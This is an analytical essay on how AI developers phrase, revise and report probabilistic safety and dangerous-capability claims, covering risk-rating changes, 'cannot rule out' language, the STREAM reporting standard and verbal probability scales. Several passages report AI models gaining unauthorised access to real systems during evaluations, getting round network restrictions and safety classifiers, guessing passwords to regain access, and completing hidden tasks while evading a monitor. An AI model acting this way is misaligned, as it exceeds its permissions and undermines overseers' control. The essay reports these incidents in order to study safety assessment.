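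The word "credible" is needed because, unless a credence is exactly 1, some imaginable run of results could overturn it. The criterion can be met only if people are allowed to set aside possibilities that are remote enough. After one clean result, the developer's credence in safety is 0.977. An alarm in a second, independent test would lower that to 0.73, below the 0.83 needed for release, so the developer shouldn't stop testing yet. After two clean results, its credence is 0.995, and one alarm would lower it only to 0.93. Two alarms in a row would still change the decision, but the chance of that is about 0.6%.

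According to *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), setting a doubt aside responsibly requires someone to identify it, consider the worst that could follow if setting it aside were a mistake, and show that the risk is below a threshold for concern. Small doubts can also add up, so ten of one kind might be acceptable when a hundred would not be. The March claim fails this standard because the developer gave the model a 30% chance of succeeding in the two-week test, which is far too high to set aside.

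After one clean result, a second test is worth only about 0.04 to the developer, compared with 0.355 for the first. If it cost 0.05, a developer that simply maximised expected value would skip it and release the model. Under Bloomfield and Rushby's criterion, the developer would first need an argument that the remaining risk was small enough to accept.

Probably no one can meet this standard for a language model. Bloomfield and Rushby say that it may be infeasible to find reasons to trust a finished machine-learning system, because such systems lack the structure and design that could supply those reasons. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied the method to part of an argument that a model lacks the ability to help with cyberattacks. That part had only seven components, but all of them had to hold, so 95% confidence in the conclusion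 required about 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). They thought this would be very hard where the components involved judgements about the future.

Barrett and colleagues suggest that using several different lines of argument for the same claim might make the target easier to reach. Building a probability into the claim itself, such as a bound on the failure rate, might also help. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend doing this whenever a claim needs a number.

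## How AI developers have worded their safety claims and revised them

Developers often have to revise their published safety claims because they cannot remove every credible doubt about a language model. In 2026, Anthropic raised one of its main ratings, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, from "very low" on 24 July to "low" on 14 August. The August report covered models that already existed on 15 July, so the change was not due to a new model.

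### From "very low" to "low"

The wording dates from October 2025, when *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the models that Anthropic had deployed by that summer. Anthropic used the same grade in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model, but added a comparison with earlier models. Its system cards for Claude Sonnet 5 in June and Claude Opus 5 in July follow the same pattern.

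| Date | Document | Rating of misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pilot report | "very low, but not fully negligible" |
| Spring 2026 | Mythos Preview risk report | "very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| 30 June 2026 | Sonnet 5 system card | "very low", "though higher than for previous Sonnet models" |
| 24 July 2026 | Opus 5 system card | "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview" |
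| 14 August 2026 | Risk Report | "low" |
| 1 September 2026 | Fable 5.1 system card | "low rather than very low" |

Anthropic thought the risk had risen with Mythos Preview but still graded the risk "very low". If the risk was already near the top of that grade, the change in wording in August could reflect a smaller increase than the one in the spring.

Several incidents became public between the July card and the August report. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems three times during cybersecurity evaluations. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models had deliberately been run without cyber safeguards, and they reached the internet because a third party's test environment was misconfigured. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken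 unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests, in which testers had intentionally given the model internet access.

The Opus 5 card had already described milder behaviour of this kind. In rare cases during internal use, the model had tried to get round network restrictions or safety classifiers to finish a task. After an earlier version was accidentally logged out of a service, it had tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic did not think occasional actions like these reflected significant risk.

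Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), reported that Anthropic cited the incidents when it raised the rating. But in the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic wrote that it had raised the rating "even though we believed our arguments likely still supported a lower risk designation". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the August report, which gives that lower designation as "very low", and concludes that Anthropic was responding to uncertainty rather than new evidence. That isn't quite right, because the incidents were new evidence about how the models behave. It is hard to see how the risk could be "low" if the arguments probably supported "very low".

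One answer is that the rating is an average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "very low" means below 0.2%. In July a developer is 98% confident that the risk is 0.1%, but thinks there is a 2% chance that it has missed something in its arguments and the risk is 3%. This makes its overall probability of catastrophe about 0.16%, which is "very low". After the incidents, it raises the chance that it has missed something to 10%. Its overall probability rises to 0.39%, which is above the limit, although it is still 90% confident that the risk is 0.1%.

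Anthropic may instead have chosen a rating above its own estimate to be cautious. Its wording allows either interpretation, but readers can take "low" as Anthropic's best estimate only under the first.

### Replaced or withdrawn?

In July, Anthropic wrote that "we currently believe" the risk was very low. In September, it wrote that it had "increased" its assessment and that "we now assess" the risk as low. Anthropic thus replaced the July rating without calling it a mistake. It used a different verb when it did make a mistake. The executive summary of its June system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 gave the misalignment risk as "low", while a later section gave it as "very low". The changelog Anthropic (2026) added to the card on 25 June lists this discrepancy as "corrected". The correction involved no new evidence, although a reader who saw only the two versions of the summary might have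 thought that the risk had fallen.

A contextualist who counts only evidence in hand can accept that the July and August ratings were both true when Anthropic published them. The July rating looks worse if evidence within reach also counts. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reported that the misconfigured evaluations dated back to April, so at least some of the evidence existed on 24 July, and Anthropic found it by reviewing past runs. If the records of those runs support a rating of "low", they already did before the Opus 5 card came out.

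A relativist would say the July rating is false as assessed today, if today's evidence does support "low" over "very low". Anthropic's remark about its arguments leaves some doubt that it does. An expressivist can explain the cautious interpretation more easily, because a company can recommend more worry than it feels. On the failure-rate view, the models had the same tendencies on both dates, so the two ratings can't both have been right unless the safeguards around the models had changed.

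Developers also need to state the conditions under which they measured a failure rate. In a follow-up letter, US Rep. Casar's office asked Anthropic which models, period and types of evaluation its review of 141,006 runs had covered, and whether it could now affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. If all three came from those runs, the rate is about one incident per 47,000 runs. But that rate means little until Anthropic says what the review covered, since most of the runs may have given the model no chance to reach the internet.

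The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, called the August report a "moderately positive update overall", assuming that Anthropic had not left out the worst. He had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected the company to disclose them all. A reader with those expectations can reasonably become more confident after reading bad news that is less bad than he feared.

### A rating changed in hindsight

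The August report also revised an earlier judgement about known chemical and biological weapons. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, calls this a "quiet retroactive downgrade". Anthropic had found an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen conversations for dangerous content. According to The Next Web's headline, 133 million contractor chats went unfiltered.

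This revision differs from the one about misalignment because the earlier judgement relied on Anthropic's false belief that its filters were running on certain traffic. Even the narrowest contextualists, who judge a probability claim by what the speaker *knows*, can say that the earlier rating was wrong, because nobody can know that a filter is running when it isn't. The staff's evidence in February was weaker than they realised, and no later test of the model's abilities was needed to show it.

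### What "cannot rule out" means

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which are safeguards against weapons misuse and theft of the model. Anthropic had not concluded that the model had crossed the threshold that required them, but said it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had been able to for earlier models. OpenAI made a similar statement about Astra on 7 August 2026. On 1 September, it decided that Astra, by then called GPT-6 Astra, was its first model at the Critical level for cyberattack.

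"We cannot rule out that the model has the capability" is a claim of possibility. Suppose a developer rules out a capability only when it is at least 95% confident that the model lacks it. It then cannot rule the capability out if it sees more than a 5% chance that the model has it, but it can say that the model *probably* has it only if it puts the chance above 50%. A developer that puts the chance at 20% can truthfully write both "we cannot rule this out" and "the model probably cannot do this".

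A developer can also be unable to rule a capability either in or out, as is normal before testing starts. By contrast, a model can't both probably have a capability and probably lack it.

"Cannot rule out" is stronger than "have not ruled out", though. A developer that has run no tests has not ruled anything out, but it might be able to do so in an afternoon. If evidence the developer could obtain counts, "cannot" is false whenever a feasible test would rule the capability out. OpenAI's August statement is true even by this stricter standard if Astra already had the capability then, rather than gaining it through later training, because no accurate test can rule out a capability that a model has.

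The word "we" also affects how the theories treat the statement. If the later tests had instead shown that Astra fell well short of Critical, a relativist in September would have called "Astra might have Critical capability" false. But "we cannot rule it out" was explicitly about OpenAI's knowledge in August, so the relativist would still have counted it as true of August. Ordinary readers may be less careful, since people in Skovgaard-Olsen and Cantwell's experiment changed their verdicts on "for all we know" much as they did on "might". An expressivist would take OpenAI to be advising people to keep the possibility open and prepare for it. On the failure-rate view, the August statement reported no rate, so even a very low rate would not have made it false. The September finding was about the model itself, so its truth depended on what Astra could do.

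### Why a possibility is enough to trigger safeguards

Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026) that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. OpenAI paused the work before it had concluded that the model was at the Critical level.

That makes sense if missing a dangerous capability is much worse than guarding against one that isn't there. Suppose using safeguards loses 1 unit of value, and leaving them off loses 20 if the model has the capability. Safeguards are then worth having whenever the chance that the model has the capability is above 5%. A developer that waited until the model "probably" had it would go without safeguards at 10%, accepting an expected loss of 2 to avoid a loss of 1.

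The trigger for safeguards also affects a developer's incentive to test. If safeguards apply only once a model probably has a capability, a developer can avoid them by not testing thoroughly, whereas it has to run good tests to avoid safeguards that apply until it rules the capability out.

The disadvantage is that almost any worrying possibility can meet the condition, especially if the developer hedges it further. In its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which thezvi quotes at length, Google wrote that "we cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching several significant capability thresholds". The thresholds covered help with high-impact cyberattacks, dangerous biological information, and the stealth and situational awareness a model would need to evade human oversight. "Unmitigated" means without Google's safeguards, which Google says it has put in place. "Approaching" makes the claim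 weaker than OpenAI's, since a model can approach a threshold without reaching it.

Still, the risks left open by several such statements can add up to a larger one. If a model had an independent 20% chance of having crossed each of three thresholds, the chance that it had crossed at least one would be about 49% (1 − 0.8³). Readers can't tell from Google's wording whether the chances for its models are anywhere near that high.

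### When the tests stop ruling anything out

A rule-out test is meant to be easier than the capability of concern, so that a model that fails it almost certainly lacks the capability. The method stops working once models pass. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic judged that the model could not fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. But the model's test scores had roughly reached the point where Anthropic could no longer easily use them to rule this out. Anthropic based its judgment mainly on staff impressions of the model on long, complex tasks and on an internal survey of 16 people. None of them thought the model could do the job, even with tools and prompting likely to exist in the near future.

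If those 16 were a random sample of staff, the 95% upper bound on the share who thought otherwise would be about 17%. But that figure only limits how many staff disagreed, and 16 colleagues with similar experience of a model could all be wrong in the same way. Asking about near-future tools was sensible because it made the claim cover some of the period in which people would rely on it.

After seeing the February report and some non-public material, METR objected to Anthropic's grounds for rating the risk from automated research "very low". The objection concerned the same model and weaker ones. It is more serious on the view that only evidence in hand counts. On that view, "the risk is very low" means that Anthropic's evidence makes it very low, so if the evidence does not do that, the claim was false when Anthropic made it. Anthropic could answer that it had better evidence than it put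 in the report or showed to METR.

By July, Opus 5 had beaten the top human performance thresholds on all but two of Anthropic's automated research tasks. Anthropic wrote that the suite no longer provided evidence that the model fell short of the company's risk thresholds. By the expected-credence rule, if failing would have made Anthropic more confident that the model lacked the capability, passing should have made it less confident. The effect may have been tiny, since earlier models had passed most of the tasks and Anthropic presumably expected Opus 5 to do the same. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes even a low score less reassuring.

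High scores can be hard to interpret too. The Fable 5.1 card describes a test of whether a version of the model without safety training could run an online influence campaign by itself. The model scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of concern, but Anthropic called the result "inconclusive", partly because the test used simulated people. In July, Anthropic had reported without this reservation that Opus 5 remained well below the level needed to run such a campaign. The difference in treatment is reasonable if simulated people are easier to manipulate than real ones, because a model that can't manipulate them would probably fail with real people too, while one that can might still fail. If simulated people are harder to manipulate, Anthropic should have treated the July result as the doubtful one.

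### From thresholds to overall risk

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's scaling policy, which took effect the same month as the Opus 4.6 card, relies less on deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. It calls for "a strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely, and replaces the old recommendations based on safety levels. Anthropic admits that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good risk assessment. The policy also sets a new working threshold for research automation, which is the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. A model that can do an entry-level researcher's job may still fall below this threshold.

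In the summary of the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic judges that the model "has" CB-1 capabilities, meaning that it can help people with basic training make known weapons. Later in the card, Anthropic says that it is difficult to be fully confident about this, that it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as having such capabilities, and that its test results suggest the model "may" cross the threshold. "May" is weaker than "has" because it claims only that the capabilities are possible. Treating a model *as* dangerous is a decision, so a later test could make it unnecessary but not false. Anthropic rates the resulting risk as low but not negligible because of its safeguards. An overall rating like this can stay the same after a dangerous capability is discovered if the safeguards are good enough, but a gap in the filters can undermine it even if nobody learns anything new about the model.

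The rating of a model's ability to hide its actions also depends on the oversight it is under. Anthropic argues that its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". On LinuxArena, which tests whether a model can complete hidden tasks without a monitor noticing, Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22% of the time with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, compared with 15% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic kept the claim at much the same strength, partly because it had also upgraded its monitor. Mythos 5.1 was tested against the upgraded monitor and Mythos Preview against the older one, so the underlying ability to evade detection may have grown by more than the difference between these figures. Anthropic defends the narrower claim that the model is not significantly better at undermining the company's *current* oversight than Mythos Preview was when Anthropic deployed it.

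thezvi thinks that all the major developers are moving towards overall judgements of this kind. In his view, this works if a company has a strong safety culture and keeps to the spirit of its rules, and fails completely if the people in charge only want to look safe. A fixed threshold at least lets an outsider see when a developer has changed its mind about where the line is.

### New data and corrected analysis

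A claim can also change without new evidence about the model. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In January 2026, its figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes. In March, without running new tests, METR corrected its analysis, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut would lower the Claude Opus 4.5 figure to 256 minutes. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) discusses how such assumptions affect the estimates.

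We can tell this kind of revision from the others by asking whether someone could have reached the new conclusion on the old date using only the old data. METR could have done so, but OpenAI probably could not have placed Astra at Critical on 7 August, because it needed more tests. Anthropic's change to its misalignment rating is a mixed case, because the new conclusion required information that was not in the Opus 5 card, though some of it was in records of past runs.

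If the January analysis contained an error, the January figure was a bad estimate given the evidence METR already had, as when Hacking's mate misreads the log. A contextualist can call the estimate wrong without counting any unrun test. A relativist reaches the same verdict for anyone who has the data and analyses it correctly, in January or in March. For an expressivist, METR was recommending the wrong degree of confidence from the start. On the failure-rate view, the model's true time horizon stayed the same while METR's estimate of it changed. The case is less clear if METR switched between two reasonable methods, much as two statisticians can start from different priors. METR could then prefer the new figure without having been wrong in January.

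Revisions often combine new data with new analysis. Anthropic combines many benchmarks into a single capability index, and recalculates the scores of all its models whenever it adds new benchmarks. Opus 5 scored 162.1 in July, based on 40 benchmarks, and 160.73 in September, based on 64. The drop is well within the margin of error, and a reader can't tell from the two scores alone how much of it came from the extra results and how much from the recalculation.

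Anthropic changed the software that runs a test of practical virology knowledge so that it would support newer models' settings. Opus 5 had led Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56 on the old version but trailed by 0.55 to 0.59 on the new one. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful. Anyone who had written in July, based on that test alone, that Opus 5 was probably better at practical virology would have had to reverse the claim in September.

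The meaning of a grade can change as well. In another of Anthropic's tests, models try to design DNA fragments that get past the screening used by companies that make DNA to order. In the July card, a model reached "high concern" if it evaded every screening method for at least one of ten pathogens. In the September card, it had to meet all five of the test's criteria for all ten pathogens, on every method. A model that evaded every method for only one pathogen would have reached "high concern" in July, but would not even reach "low concern" by the September definitions. The claim "this model does not reach high concern" could therefore be false under the July definition and true under the September one, with the same model, evidence and analysis. Anthropic plans to drop the test because it doubts that the scores reflect whether the designs would work.

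## How to report and read evidence about dangerous capabilities

Readers who saw "high concern" in Anthropic's July and September cards needed each card's definition of the term to tell whether anything had changed. "Probably" also needs explaining, and the explanation a reader needs depends on her theory of the word. A contextualist needs to know whose evidence the developer meant, and whether that includes tests the developer could have run. A relativist needs the data, so that she can combine them with what she already knows. An expressivist needs to know how much confidence the developer is recommending. Someone who takes the claim to report a failure rate needs the model version, the test conditions and the bound on that rate. A developer can supply all of this without deciding which theory is right.

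### The STREAM standard

McCaslin and colleagues wrote the STREAM standard after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria for reporting benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) that test chemical and biological capabilities. At most 23 criteria apply to any one benchmark, because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders. STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could get full marks for a bad test if the report described it well enough for outsiders to see that it was bad.

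One criterion covers which scores would rule a capability in or out. At a minimum, the developer must say whether any score could be strong evidence either way. For full credit, the developer must give the score ranges, justify them briefly, and say whether it set them before or after running the test. In STREAM's invented example, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence against expert-level laboratory troubleshooting, because human novices score 60% and the test is easier than real laboratory work. A score above 60% would be only minor evidence that the model has this expertise.

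A single cut-off can be much more informative in one direction than the other. Suppose a model with the ability would score below 60% only 2% of the time, and a model without it would do so half the time. A score below 60% is then 25 times as likely from a model that lacks the ability (0.5 ÷ 0.02), but a score of 60% or more is only about twice as likely from a model that has it (0.98 ÷ 0.5).

Setting the cut-off before the test is run matters because choosing it requires a judgement about the test, and a developer that has already seen a score of 58% has an interest in where the cut-off falls. People can accept this reason even if they think an unused option to retest makes no difference to the evidence.

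The elicitation criteria require the developer to say which version of the model it tested, which safeguards were active, whether the testers tried to bypass them, and what prompting methods, tools and any extra training it used. Full credit requires details such as time limits and, if possible, sample prompts. In another of STREAM's examples, a model averages 47.3% under standard conditions and 63.7% with additional supporting software, higher resource limits and the best of five answers. If the cut-off for ruling out the ability were 60%, only the first result would rule it out.

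STREAM requires a measure of statistical uncertainty and, for full credit, the number of runs. In the same example, the 95% confidence interval for the standard score is 42.1% to 52.5%, which excludes the 63.7% that the model reached with better elicitation. The interval reflects only how much the score would vary if somebody repeated the same test, so it would mislead a reader who took it as the range of the model's possible ability.

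STREAM also requires developers to say what evidence would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also say whether they registered this in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. In the example, the developer would have raised its risk rating if at least three of five conditions held. These included the model beating the average human expert on two or more benchmarks and improving novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points. A developer may still change its interpretation if something unexpected comes up, but it should say so.

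The criterion on forecasts is the most relevant to tests not yet run. It requires developers to say how better elicitation might improve the model's performance over the next three to six months. If they plan to release the model for anyone to download and modify, they must also give a forecast for the next 12 to 24 months. STREAM's imaginary developer expects users to improve the model's performance by a factor of about 1.3 within three or four months, and thinks this would probably push it into a higher risk category. The developer can truly say that the model is below that category now, even though it expects to withdraw the statement soon. STREAM requires it to report that expectation, though MacFarlane's norm for assertion wouldn't.

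None of the 28 criteria requires the developer to report a credence or list feasible tests it did not run. The closest criterion requires the developer to say whether it tried alternative test conditions and, if not, why. The developer in March could have met that requirement by writing that it had not tried specialist tools because of the cost. But a reader would still not know how likely the developer thought the tools were to make a difference.

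### How three reports scored

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, and eight of those were fully met by one or more. No report met the other seven, which included giving a sample question, describing elicitation in full, and saying concretely what would have falsified the conclusions.

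Results for individual tests were lower. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The best result for any test was 11 of 23 in the Opus 4 report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report. All three scorers had helped to write STREAM, but they invited the companies to dispute the scores. The three reports date from spring 2025, before STREAM existed, so the scores don't show how well developers report now.

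Two of their examples show how an omission can change what a reader concludes. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, the model beat the experts on three of six tests, and its scores on the other three were plausibly within the margin of error of theirs. (On one of the six, the humans had taken a harder version.) OpenAI's report gave o3 and the older o1 the same score, 59%, on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. On the version the test's designers recommend, which requires finding every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that the first result didn't show.

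Developers may still be leaving out what would change their conclusions. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 fell short of CB-2, the threshold for help with novel weapons. In one exercise, graders estimated that the participants' work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5, but gave no submission more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agreed with the decision but wanted to know what higher number would have met the threshold. Without a stated cut-off, readers can't tell whether 30 days, or a 6 for feasibility, would have changed Anthropic's judgment.

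Part of the difficulty comes from the policies that define the thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria and found a median score of 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. A developer can't say which result would show an unacceptable risk until it has defined "unacceptable".

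### Matching the claim to what others can check

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, require any paper that makes safety claims to include an inventory of them. For each claim, the authors would state its scope, what someone would need in order to check it, and any uncertainty due to elicitation or later changes in the model. They would also ask for one of three levels of disclosure.

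At the public level, authors would release enough for anyone to rerun the test, and could make their claim without qualification. If publication would be dangerous, a confidential panel or approved auditors could examine the material instead, and authors could make a strong but qualified claim. If even confidential review was impossible, authors could mention the claim as context, but could not use it to argue that a model was below a threshold or safe enough to release.

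The third rule limits what a developer can ask readers to accept in a paper, which can seem unfair when the developer has excellent secret evidence. That evidence may justify the developer's claim, and the claim may be true, but readers don't gain that justification just by reading the conclusion.

The proposal would bind only people who submit papers to NeurIPS, but developers make most of their safety claims in reports they publish themselves. It might still influence those reports, which often cite NeurIPS research.

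Anthropic's advice on testing, *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026), explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of tests that somebody built. Taken literally, the phrase then describes existing evidence, so a later test that favoured the older model would not make it false. But Anthropic also warns that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". That warning would be hard to understand if the claim were only about the scores, since a higher score on a bad test would still make the claim true.

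According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic recommends checking automated graders against human experts, reporting statistical uncertainty, and documenting test settings so that others can reproduce the results. These recommendations overlap with STREAM's, but they concern tests of a model's propensity to cause harm rather than its capabilities. A good score on such tests can't rule out a dangerous capability, because a model that declines dangerous requests may still be able to carry them out for someone who gets past its safeguards.

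### What readers take "probably" to imply

If a mechanic says your brakes are probably fine, you assume he has looked at them. He didn't say so, and he could add "but I haven't looked" without contradicting himself. The philosopher Paul Grice called such an inference an implicature. We make it because we assume that speakers are trying to be helpful and will mention what matters to the listener.

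"The model probably cannot do this" likewise suggests that the developer has run the obvious tests. The suggestion is stronger than in casual conversation, because a model report exists to describe testing and the developer knows far more about the model than readers do. So the March claim could have been true given the evidence at the time and still have misled people. A regulator could criticise the developer for this without taking a side on what "probably" means.

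The developer can remove this suggestion by listing what it didn't do. A vague disclaimer, such as "further testing may reveal additional capabilities", is much less useful. It is true of every model, so readers can't learn from it that this developer skipped a particular two-week test.

### Words, numbers and confidence

In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that there was a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who had helped produce the estimate, had in mind a probability of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what probability they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

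Some institutions now assign probability ranges to such words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, and the US intelligence agencies use different scales.

| Phrase | IPCC | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |

A 40% risk is "unlikely" on the American scale but not on the IPCC's, so a developer that adopts a scale has to say which one. Neither scale suits very rare catastrophes. The IPCC's lowest standard category, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from 0 to 1%, but a 0.9% chance of catastrophe is much worse than a 0.001% chance.

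Publishing a scale isn't enough either. In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked volunteers to interpret sentences from IPCC reports. The volunteers tended to read the probability words as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, even when they could consult the scale. Printing the numerical range beside the word in each sentence helped. If readers of model reports do the same, they will take "very unlikely" to mean a larger risk than the developer intended, and "very likely safe" to mean a lower chance of safety.

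The IPCC has a separate scale for confidence, from very low to very high, which reflects the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. Confidence in this sense is close to the weight of evidence. Under the American standard, analysts also separate confidence from likelihood, and they are not supposed to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

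AI developers sometimes make a similar distinction. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, notes that Anthropic concluded Claude Mythos Preview likely had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk, but was only "moderately confident". A reader could easily think that the likelihood and the confidence measure the same thing.

Verbal grades are especially hard to interpret when a developer combines them. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argues that severe, widespread and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". It bases this on four supporting claims, two of which use "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader starts at a 50% probability of such misalignment, that the argument for either "unlikely" claim alone would lower this to 20%, and that the argument for either "somewhat unlikely" claim alone would lower it to 35%.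 If the four arguments are independent, together they lower the probability to about 1.8%. If they all rely on the same evidence, it may stay near 20%. So whether "very unlikely" is justified depends largely on how much the arguments overlap, which readers can't tell from the verbal grades alone.

### Making confidence reproducible

Even with numbers, two assessors may disagree about the same evidence. To make such judgements easier to repeat, Barrett and colleagues (2025) proposed adapting the Delphi method for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. In the Delphi method, experts give anonymous estimates with reasons, see one another's answers and then revise their own. The adapted version replaces all the experts with language models. Outsiders can read the reasons, and can rerun the procedure if they have the same models and instructions.

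Repeating an estimate doesn't make it accurate, though. Language models learn from much the same text, so a panel of them may all overlook specialist tools and agree on 90%, and a second run would probably reproduce the mistake. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to put numbers on confidence, though they thought trying could improve a safety case. The procedure seems more useful for finding out why estimates differ than for justifying trust in the final figure.

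### The March claim in full

With some details made up, the developer in the 60-attempt case could have written this:

> Between 2 and 13 March we tested version 3.1 of the model, the version we plan to release, with its safeguards switched off. It attempted the task 60 times, using web search and a coding tool but no specialist tools, and failed every time. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the 95% upper bound on the success rate under these conditions is 4.9%. We think there is a 65% probability that the model cannot do the task, even with any tools that a determined attacker could get before our next assessment, due by 15 September. We could have run a two-week test with specialist tools, but did not because it would have delayed the release. We think there is a 30% chance that the model would succeed in that test. We would withdraw our claim after one confirmed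 success, and raise our figure to about 93% if the model failed throughout.

The numbers are consistent. A success, which has a 30% chance, would reduce the 65% to zero. Otherwise, the figure would rise to 0.65 ÷ 0.7, or about 93%, so the expected credence is still 65%. The remaining 7% allows for abilities that the test would miss and tools that become available later.

After the institute's test in June, everything in the first paragraph is still correct. The 65% no longer holds, and the developer has already said how it will respond. Contextualists, relativists and expressivists can still disagree about whether the 65% claim was *true* in March, but all can agree that the developer must now withdraw it.

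Writing the claim out also makes it look much weaker. In the earlier example, where releasing an unsafe model was five times as bad as releasing a safe one was good, the developer needed a credence above 83% that the model was safe to justify releasing it. Few readers would accept 65% credence that a model lacks a dangerous capability when two more weeks of testing could settle most of the doubt. "Probably" covers both 65% and 95%, and a company that wants to release a product may prefer the word partly for that reason.

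### Three misreadings

When testers report "We found no evidence that the model can do this", the strength of the evidence that it cannot depends on how likely they were to detect the ability if the model had it. Readers can easily overlook this and read the report as "we found evidence that it cannot". Suppose a reader starts at 50% and the test never gives a false alarm. If the test would detect the ability 90% of the time, finding nothing should raise her credence that the model lacks it to about 91%. If the test would detect it only 10% of the time, her credence should rise to about 53%. Anthropic's statement that it saw "no indication" that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive capabilities is reassuring only to the extent that its tests would have detected that ability.

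People can also read an old claim as if it were current. Suppose a developer was 90% confident in January that a model lacked an ability, and that each month there is a 5% chance that somebody invents a tool that gives it the ability. By the following January, a reader who has heard no news should be only about 49% confident that the model still lacks it (0.9 × 0.95¹² ≈ 0.49). She could no longer say "The model probably cannot do this", even though nobody had run another test. An expiry date on the claim would help, as would a link from the old report to any later withdrawal. It also helps to check the version number, because a developer may update a model without changing its name.

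Readers may take "we cannot rule this out" to mean "the model probably has this ability", especially when the developer switches on expensive safeguards at the same time. The research organisation Epoch AI examined developers' tests for biological risk and concluded that they don't provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop bioweapons, partly because the tests may miss important physical obstacles. But Epoch AI thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating its AI Safety Level 3 precautions, because the results made the danger plausible. A developer can prevent this misreading by adding its own estimate, for example "we think it more likely than not that the model lacks this ability".

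### What fuller disclosure costs

The full March statement could help an attacker, because it reveals that the model fails without specialist tools and that the developer thinks it might succeed with them. Naming the tools, or the step at which the attempts failed, would help an attacker more. If test questions are published, later models may learn the answers in training, and their scores would then show little about what they can do.

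STREAM lets a developer leave hazardous details out of a report if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and includes that party's statement. Developers can also redact a sample question while leaving enough to show how hard it is. In the March case, the public version could mention "additional tools", and an institute could confirm that it had seen the list and found the 30% estimate reasonable.

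Reporting also takes time. McCaslin and colleagues tried to limit this by asking mainly for information that a careful developer already has, and they found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria. The commercial disadvantage may be harder to avoid, because a developer that lists the tests it skipped will look less careful than a rival that skipped the same tests and did not say so. This is a reason for a regulator or industry body to require such lists from every developer.

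Readers who rely on an outside review also need to know what the reviewers saw and what they were free to publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state both at the start of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they wrote for METR. They used only Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and they describe the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed its publication, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

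This tells readers a good deal, but if a company can veto reviews, the public may see only the favourable ones, just as it may see only the last of several safety tests. Reviewers who work only from a company's own report can judge whether its conclusions follow from the evidence it describes, but not whether it leaves any out.

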